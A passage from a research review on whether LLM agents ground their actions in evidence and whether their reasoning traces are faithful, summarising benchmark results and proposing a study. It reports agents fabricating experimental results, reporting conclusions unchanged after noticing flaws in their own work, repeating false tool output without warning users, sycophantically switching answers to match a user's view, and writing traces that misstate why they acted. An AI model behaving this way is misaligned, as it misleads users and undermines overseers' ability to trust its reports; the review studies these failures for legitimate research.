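The labelling method may also have raised the figure. A result counts as ignored if it has no link to later reasoning, and the labelling model processed only a few messages at a time, so it could miss a result that the agent used much later. It was also instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of. Three experts agreed with 95.7% of its labels on 25 traces, but they were reviewing the model's existing labels, which makes agreement more likely.

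Many traces may not have contained a refutation, so the 26% doesn't mean that agents ignored three-quarters of refutations. Unresolved contradictions appeared in 8 to 24% of traces, depending on the model. The third model was GPT-4o, from 2024. All three models are well behind the best of late 2026, so these rates are weak evidence of how current agents behave.

A simpler experiment gives clearer evidence that agents don't always act on their judgements. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave agents a search source that kept failing. Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgements, the agents called its results useless 97 to 100% of the time, but most of them rarely stopped using it for that reason. When they stopped depended on the evidence only if the harness made them answer after five useless results in a row.

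### Accepting false tool results

Agents also make the opposite error and trust evidence that they should question. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what three tools returned to 14 models. They replaced answers in web search results with plausible wrong ones, put false claims into summaries written by another model, and changed the numbers that a code tool printed. The table shows how often the models repeated the false content in their final answers, in percent:

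| Tool | All items | Items the model gets right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code tool | 35.5 | 33.5 |

By VitaminC's standard, following altered search results would be a success, because the answer changed with the evidence. Following them isn't necessarily a mistake in this test either, since people search because memory can be out of date. The false answer to each question was also fixed, so searching again would tend to confirm it. In a smaller search test, newer models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 also accepted about half of the false answers.

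The models' reliance on wrong code output is harder to defend, because the tasks were single arithmetic operations and the models solved 85% of them without the tool. Even when the printed number was too large or too small by a factor of 2 to 101, they repeated it 24.5% of the time.

When two Qwen reasoning models gave the code tool's false answer, 88 to 96% of their traces mentioned a conflict and 64 to 73% included the correct value. Yet across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false content warned the user. This doesn't establish whether the traces are unfaithful, because a trace can accurately report a doubt that the agent doesn't act on.

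Yang and colleagues also trained linear probes on three models' activations after the code tool had returned a result. The probes separated true results from false ones almost perfectly, so the activations contained information about whether the result was true. Pushing the activations in the direction associated with false results generally made the models repeat fewer false results, but accuracy improved only a little. Strong pushes also caused errors when the tool was right.

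### Worse than no evidence

If false evidence lowers an agent's score, the tool may have become less useful or actively harmful. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, distinguish these possibilities by adding a condition in which the tool returns no evidence. Only the tool's replies differ between conditions, while the prompt, available actions and eight-step limit stay the same. Scores measure word overlap with the right answer on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, and accuracy on FEVER.

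| Test and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5 7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

In every row, misleading evidence was worse than none. These figures also show how reliable a tool has to be before it is worth using. Suppose the tool returns correct evidence for a share p of the questions and misleading evidence for the rest. Using it beats having no evidence when

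p > (none − misleading) / (correct − misleading)

On HotpotQA this gives 44% for Qwen and 79% for GPT-4o. The stronger model needs a more reliable tool because it already answers more questions correctly without one, so a faulty tool can turn more right answers into wrong ones.

The "misleading" evidence was mostly irrelevant text, though, not text stating a false answer. An agent that declined to answer or ran out of steps would also score poorly on HotpotQA. The 3.1% accuracy on FEVER is far below chance, so the agent may often have given no verdict or reported insufficient evidence. On PFaithBench, abstaining is the correct response when the passages lack the answer. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that agents believed false information. They do show that agents failed to fall back on what they knew when the search returned nothing useful.

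Wrong pages on related topics had a similar effect, lowering Qwen's HotpotQA score to 9.5. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen scored 39.1, close to the 44.8 it reached with correct evidence throughout. Runs in which Qwen used more hedging words at the first step were more likely to fail.

### Depending on evidence and weighing it

An agent whose answer changes with every tool result depends on its evidence but may not be weighing it. Weighing evidence means giving each result influence according to how reliable its source is and how well it fits what the agent already knows. Edited-evidence and removed-evidence pairs don't test this, because they change the content of the evidence, not how much the agent should trust it.

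Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by adding reliability labels to the same false search results and telling six models to take the labels into account. The models repeated the false answer 74.9% of the time when the label was "High" and 70.3% when it was "Low". With numerical labels, the rates were 73.7% at 0.95 and 71.5% at 0.10. The rate for weak sources needn't be zero, because a poor source may be the only one available for a fact the model doesn't know. But a difference of about two points between 0.10 and 0.95 is very small.

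General advice to be sceptical can make models less accurate when the evidence is correct. When Yang and colleagues told the models to compare search results with what they already knew, the models accepted fewer false answers (67.6%, down from 75.4%), but their accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to check conflicting results with further tool calls did not reduce accuracy, but it lowered acceptance of false answers only to 70.0%. This second instruction worked better with the code tool, where acceptance fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, perhaps because an agent can check a calculation by another method, while a second search may return the same false answer.

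## Do grounding failures predict unfaithful reasoning in agents?

Grounding is whether an agent's action depends on the evidence, and faithfulness is whether its reasoning trace reflects what produced the action. Either can fail without the other, since an agent can pay a refund on weak evidence and admit it, or pay on good evidence and give some other reason. In the table below, the agent is told to pay only if Ana approved the refund, and it pays in every cell.

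| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded action | The agent reads Ana's approval, pays because of it and says so. | The agent finds Ana's approval in a mailbox that is off limits, pays because of it, and writes that company policy covers the refund. |
| Ungrounded action | The agent can't find the record, pays anyway and writes that it is guessing. | The agent never opens the record, pays, and writes that the record shows Ana's approval. |

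Researchers use "faithful" for more than one of these properties. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, call a reasoning step unfaithful if the available evidence doesn't support it. In their opening example, an agent correctly answers "Animorphs" after writing that a phrase in the question reminds it of a particular book. They count this as unfaithful because the agent never checked the connection. But the agent may have guessed from that association, in which case the trace accurately describes how it got its answer.

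Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, call a trace perceptually faithful if the image supports its steps, and behaviorally faithful if it reflects the model's decision. They note that a trace can have both properties, only one, or neither. A model can write a step from memory that the image happens to support, so a perceptually faithful trace is not necessarily grounded.

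### What "predict" could mean

The question in the heading could refer to any of three claims:

- Models that fail more pair tests have less faithful traces.
- When an agent fails on a particular case, its trace for that case is more likely to be unfaithful.
- Improving an agent's grounding makes its traces more faithful.

The claim about models can be true without the claim about cases. Suppose model A fails 10% of pairs and writes unfaithful traces for 20% of cases, while model B fails 40% and writes them for 50%. Comparing the models would show a link. But within each model, unfaithful traces might be just as common on the pairs it passed as on those it failed. Both claims could be true without the causal one if something else, such as how the models were trained, affects both grounding and faithfulness.

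None of the studies below ran both minimal-pair tests and tests of faithful reasoning on the same agents, so the evidence for all three claims is indirect.

### Comparing models

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, measure faithfulness by interfering with a model's reasoning. The model first answers a question normally, giving output o. The researchers then ask again, but begin the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a different answer, as though the model had written it. The model continues from there and gives output o′. The score is

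faithful = χ(o) · χ(o′) · κ(o, o′)

Here χ is 1 if the reasoning, any explanation and the answer all support the same conclusion, or if the model openly justifies a change. κ is 1 if the inserted argument changes either the conclusion of the model's later reasoning or its final answer.

Across 12 open models and seven types of task, 49.7% of cases failed. Faithfulness ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion. Inconsistency in the models' normal outputs was comparatively rare, so the overall failure rate doesn't mean that half of ordinary traces are unfaithful.

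The formula also penalises models for openly correcting a flaw. If a model notices the flaw, says so and returns to its original answer, neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, so κ is 0 and the model counts as unfaithful, even though its trace may be accurate. Scores were lowest on code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%), and highest on legal questions (70.2%). Han and colleagues suggest that models often correct errors in code and mathematics without mentioning them, but corrections that models do mention would also lower the score.

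Han and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and faithfulness (0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31). But they had first removed the average differences between models and between tasks, so the result can't show whether more accurate models are more faithful. They also didn't measure grounding, so it can't show whether grounding failures predict unfaithful reasoning.

General capability could create a link between models if stronger models did better on both measures. On the grounding side, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, found no clear advantage for stronger models. Their agents look for the cause of faults in data systems, such as an out-of-date exchange rate that makes a revenue figure wrong. The researchers create each fault themselves, so they know its cause and which objects in the system provide evidence for it. If π is the set of these objects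 and V is the set that the agent inspected, then

evidence recall = |V ∩ π| / |π|

Kwok and colleagues count a correct diagnosis as ungrounded if its evidence recall is below one half. Each model made 128 attempts:

| Model | Correct diagnoses, % | Share of correct diagnoses that were ungrounded, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 68.8 | 14.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3 | 17.3 |
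| GLM-5.2 | 49.2 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.4 | 17.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5 | 16.0 |

The rank correlation between the two columns was −0.25, and a regression on the individual answers found a relationship in the opposite direction. Neither result was statistically significant. With only seven models, an ordinary correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 in magnitude to be distinguishable from zero, so this comparison could easily have missed a real trend.

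"Ungrounded" also has a narrower meaning here than in the table of refunds. All 75 ungrounded correct answers came from cases with a visible failure, such as an error message. There were 105 correct answers in the other cases, and none were ungrounded. Some messages name the faulty column, so an agent can find the cause without tracing it. When Kwok and colleagues hid the logs and made the problem description generic, GPT-5 mini's ungrounded correct answers fell from 15% of attempts to zero, and its accuracy fell from 35% to 10%. Its answers had evidently depended on a clue in the text. An agent that used this shortcut and wrote "the error message names this column" would be describing its reasoning faithfully, even though its answer was ungrounded.

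Like SafeActBench's ledger, evidence recall covers only what an agent saw, not what it used. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kwok and colleagues replaced relevant evidence with an access restriction as soon as the agent reached it. Of 17 diagnoses that had been correct and grounded, only 2 changed. The agent may have found the same information elsewhere, but the result is a reason to treat evidence recall as a measure of what an agent examined rather than what its diagnosis depended on.

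In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight systems on 100 scientific research tasks. Another agent then searched the code, logs and reports for 45 types of failure. Unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems. In 72% of runs, for example, the report described a different procedure from the one the code carried out. Invented evidence varied much more between systems. Made-up results appeared in 3 of 100 runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 for Qwen3.7-Max.

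If every system makes unsupported claims equally often, the rate of such claims can't explain why some systems have more faithful traces than others. But the systems may differ more than their similar rates suggest, because Fei and colleagues count the runs that contain a given type of failure. A report with one unsupported claim therefore counts the same as a report with ten.

The most common failure was a different one, in which the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged. This happened in 82.5% of runs. In one run, the agent recognized that its baseline was broken, didn't make the one-line fix, and opened its abstract with the resulting false claim. The self-review may well have faithfully recorded what the agent had noticed, but the abstract misled the reader. Fei and colleagues consider the labels for this group of failures less certain than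 the others.

### Training as a common cause

Some unfaithfulness seems to come from training, whatever the model's grounding. Han and colleagues compared versions of two small models at different stages of training:

| Model | Base version, % faithful | After imitating examples, % faithful | After reinforcement learning as well, % faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 59.3 | 60.1 | 46.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 65.9 | 61.4 | 50.9 |

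This kind of reinforcement learning mainly rewards correct answers in the right format, so a model can get the reward even when its trace contradicts its answer. Han and colleagues also applied a widely used reward for step-by-step reasoning to outputs from four DeepSeek models. Inconsistent outputs scored slightly higher on average than consistent ones (0.67 against 0.63). Some of the drop in faithfulness could still reflect a useful skill, if reinforcement learning made the models better at recovering from a bad start.

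Zhang and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning also makes models answer without evidence on PFaithBench. If both suspicions are right, models with more of this training would tend to do worse on both grounding and faithfulness, so the two would be correlated across models even if neither affected the other.

### Looking at single cases

On single cases, part of the link follows from the definitions. Suppose that a trace is judged only on whether it correctly reports that the approval record mattered. If the payment didn't depend on the record, a trace that credits the record is unfaithful. If the payment did depend on it, a trace that leaves the record out is unfaithful. Let c₀ be the share of ungrounded payments whose traces credit the record, and c₁ the same share for grounded payments. Then

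P(unfaithful | ungrounded) = c₀

P(unfaithful | grounded) = 1 − c₁

An ungrounded payment is therefore more likely to have an unfaithful trace whenever c₀ + c₁ is greater than 1. Four of the models that Abbas and colleagues tested cited a source for nearly everything, which easily meets this condition. If a citation means that the source mattered, nearly all of these models' claims from memory had unfaithful citations. For an agent that usually admits when it is guessing, c₀ would be low and the link could disappear.

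This argument applies only to actions that didn't depend on the record, and a failed pair doesn't always show that they didn't. Suppose that in the swapped record Ben approved the refund, but the agent mistakes him for Ana, pays, and writes that the record shows her approval. The statement is false, but it accurately reports the misreading that led to the payment. The same ambiguity affected the audit that swapped legal authorities. Failures on removed-evidence pairs may predict unfaithful traces better than failures on swap pairs, because there is no approval left to misread.

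Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, examined individual decisions by agents playing Texas Hold'em poker. One question was whether the agents carried out the conclusions they stated. The answer depended heavily on how a program extracted those conclusions:

| Model | Action differs from conclusion found in free text | Action differs from conclusion on a labelled line |
|---|---|---|
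| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |

Agents often mention several possible moves before choosing one, and the program that searched free text for the chosen move often picked the wrong one. The two rates differ about twelvefold for Flash-Lite and by even more for Haiku. Judging from the reported intervals, though, Haiku's rates seem to come from different sets of decisions, so Flash-Lite gives the cleaner comparison. Any study that extracts conclusions from prose could overstate unfaithfulness in the same way.

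The agents were less reliable at drawing the right conclusion from their own reasoning. Wang had them write down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the cost of staying in as a share of the resulting pot), a rule, and a decision. The prompt supplied the rule, which was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one decision, Haiku estimated its chance at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise, but Haiku called because of the hand's "marginal strength".

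Wang sorted the agents' errors by cause:

| Cause | Claude Haiku 4.5, 653 errors | DeepSeek-Reasoner, 466 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning was far off | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Reasonable estimate, misapplied rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline decision | 28.8% | 40.1% |

When Haiku misapplied the rule, it was too cautious 99.5% of the time. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

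The agent has to estimate the chance of winning rather than look it up, so a bad estimate isn't quite a grounding failure. A misapplied rule isn't quite unfaithful reasoning either. In the example above, Haiku gave its reason for overriding the rule, so its reasoning was inconsistent but possibly faithful. Comparing these two kinds of error therefore doesn't directly compare grounding failures with unfaithful reasoning. Wang also assigned each error to only one cause, so we can't tell from the counts whether bad estimates and misapplied rules tend to occur together.

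### Does better grounding improve the trace?

Training can make agents investigate more thoroughly. Kwok and colleagues rewarded a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for inspecting the relevant evidence. The share of its correct diagnoses that were grounded rose from 83.7% to 94.6%, and its accuracy from 29.2% to 36.7%. Kwok and colleagues did not test whether the model's traces became more faithful, which the causal claim requires.

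Li and colleagues tried to improve the reasoning itself with FaithAct, a method that checks every object a vision-language model mentions in a reasoning step. One component estimates whether the object is in the image, and another tries to locate it. If a step scores too low, the model rewrites it using the results. Averaged over three models and four tests, the score for how well the image supports the reasoning rose from 46.8% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 55.9% with FaithAct.

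FaithAct uses the same checks to revise the steps and to score them, so some improvement in the scores was almost guaranteed. The checks mainly cover whether objects exist. In one of the paper's examples, a model describes a black bicycle as yellow, apparently because of a yellow bus nearby. Both objects are in the picture, so a check for existence alone could miss this binding error. Li and colleagues expect that better support will make traces reflect decisions more closely, but acknowledge that they did not measure this.

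Yuan and colleagues' method, SAVER, audits an agent's reasoning before the agent acts. It writes several versions of the reasoning, looks for unsupported steps and other faults, and repairs them for up to ten rounds. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, 27.4% of steps were flagged as faulty in ordinary step-by-step reasoning, compared with 9.1% in SAVER's. Here too, the same kind of audit guides the repairs and produces the score.

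SAVER's results also suggest how repairs could make a trace less faithful. Adding the repair stage cut the share of steps flagged by the audit from 37.6% to 9.1%, but the share of answers that were exactly right barely changed, from 44.0% to 43.7%. Some answers may have improved while others got worse, and in one example the agent replaced a guessed seating capacity with a figure from a source. But if a repair rewrites the justification without changing the answer, the new trace describes reasoning that did not produce the answer. The new trace would then be less faithful than the original guess, even though its steps would have better support.

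Faithfulness can also improve without better grounding. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. They rewarded a model for traces that let a second model predict how the first would have answered without the cue. To score well, a trace has to include the cue's influence if the cue affected the answer, and must not claim any influence if it didn't.

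On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a monitor reading the traces initially caught 12% of the answers that a cue had changed. After the model was trained, the monitor caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The training did not require the model to stop following cues. In one example, a user asks whether eating a husband's last doughnut was unacceptable and suggests that the answer is no. The trained model first argues for yes, then writes that it will adjust its response to match the user's view, and answers no. The improvement was much smaller for cues against an answer. On a combined measure of correct detections and false alarms, the score for Qwen3-235B rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer and from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

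### A study that could decide the question

A useful study would measure grounding and faithfulness separately on the same agents. It could work like this:

1. Build about 100 tasks like the refund, each with original, edited, removed and swapped versions of the evidence, and a version with harmless rewording. The agents should have to find the records themselves, since being handed the evidence can hide a failure to investigate.
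2. Run every version several times, because an agent may act differently on identical inputs. Score grounding by pair accuracy, separately for each type of pair.
3. Measure faithfulness with a different change, such as a manager's note that favours payment. If the note changes what the agent does, the trace should say so. If it doesn't, the trace shouldn't claim that it did. Using a separate change avoids the link that follows from the definitions alone.
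4. Have people who don't know the pair results judge the traces, and have the agents put their conclusions on a labelled line.

To test the claim about single cases, researchers could fit

log-odds(trace i, j is unfaithful) = αᵢ + βⱼ + γ · fᵢⱼ

Here αᵢ accounts for differences between models, βⱼ accounts for differences between tasks, and fᵢⱼ is the share of pairs that model i fails on task j. A positive γ would mean that a model's traces are less faithful on the tasks where its grounding is worse.

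Showing that better grounding makes reasoning more faithful requires an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign copies of one model to two kinds of training on the same tasks. One would reward actions that change correctly with the evidence, and the other would reward only correct actions on the original versions of the tasks. Neither would reward anything about the reasoning traces. If the first group's traces became more faithful than the second's, better grounding would be the likely cause.

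The claim about models is the hardest to test, because capability could affect both scores. If r_GF is the correlation between grounding and faithfulness, and r_GC and r_FC are their correlations with general capability, then the correlation that remains after controlling for capability is

(r_GF − r_GC · r_FC) / √[(1 − r_GC²)(1 − r_FC²)]

Suppose grounding and faithfulness each correlate with capability at 0.8 and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other would then be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the formula would correctly reduce it to zero.

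With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and differences in capability alone could produce one that large. Controlling for capability raises the threshold to about 0.67. With 30 models and no control, the threshold would be about 0.36, though models from the same family are not fully independent. Noisy scores would also pull the correlation towards zero, as they may have done in CompHall's comparison of binding errors with hallucination. A null result from ten models would therefore be weak evidence against a link. The comparison of single cases could be informative with fewer models, because each model would contribute 100 tasks.
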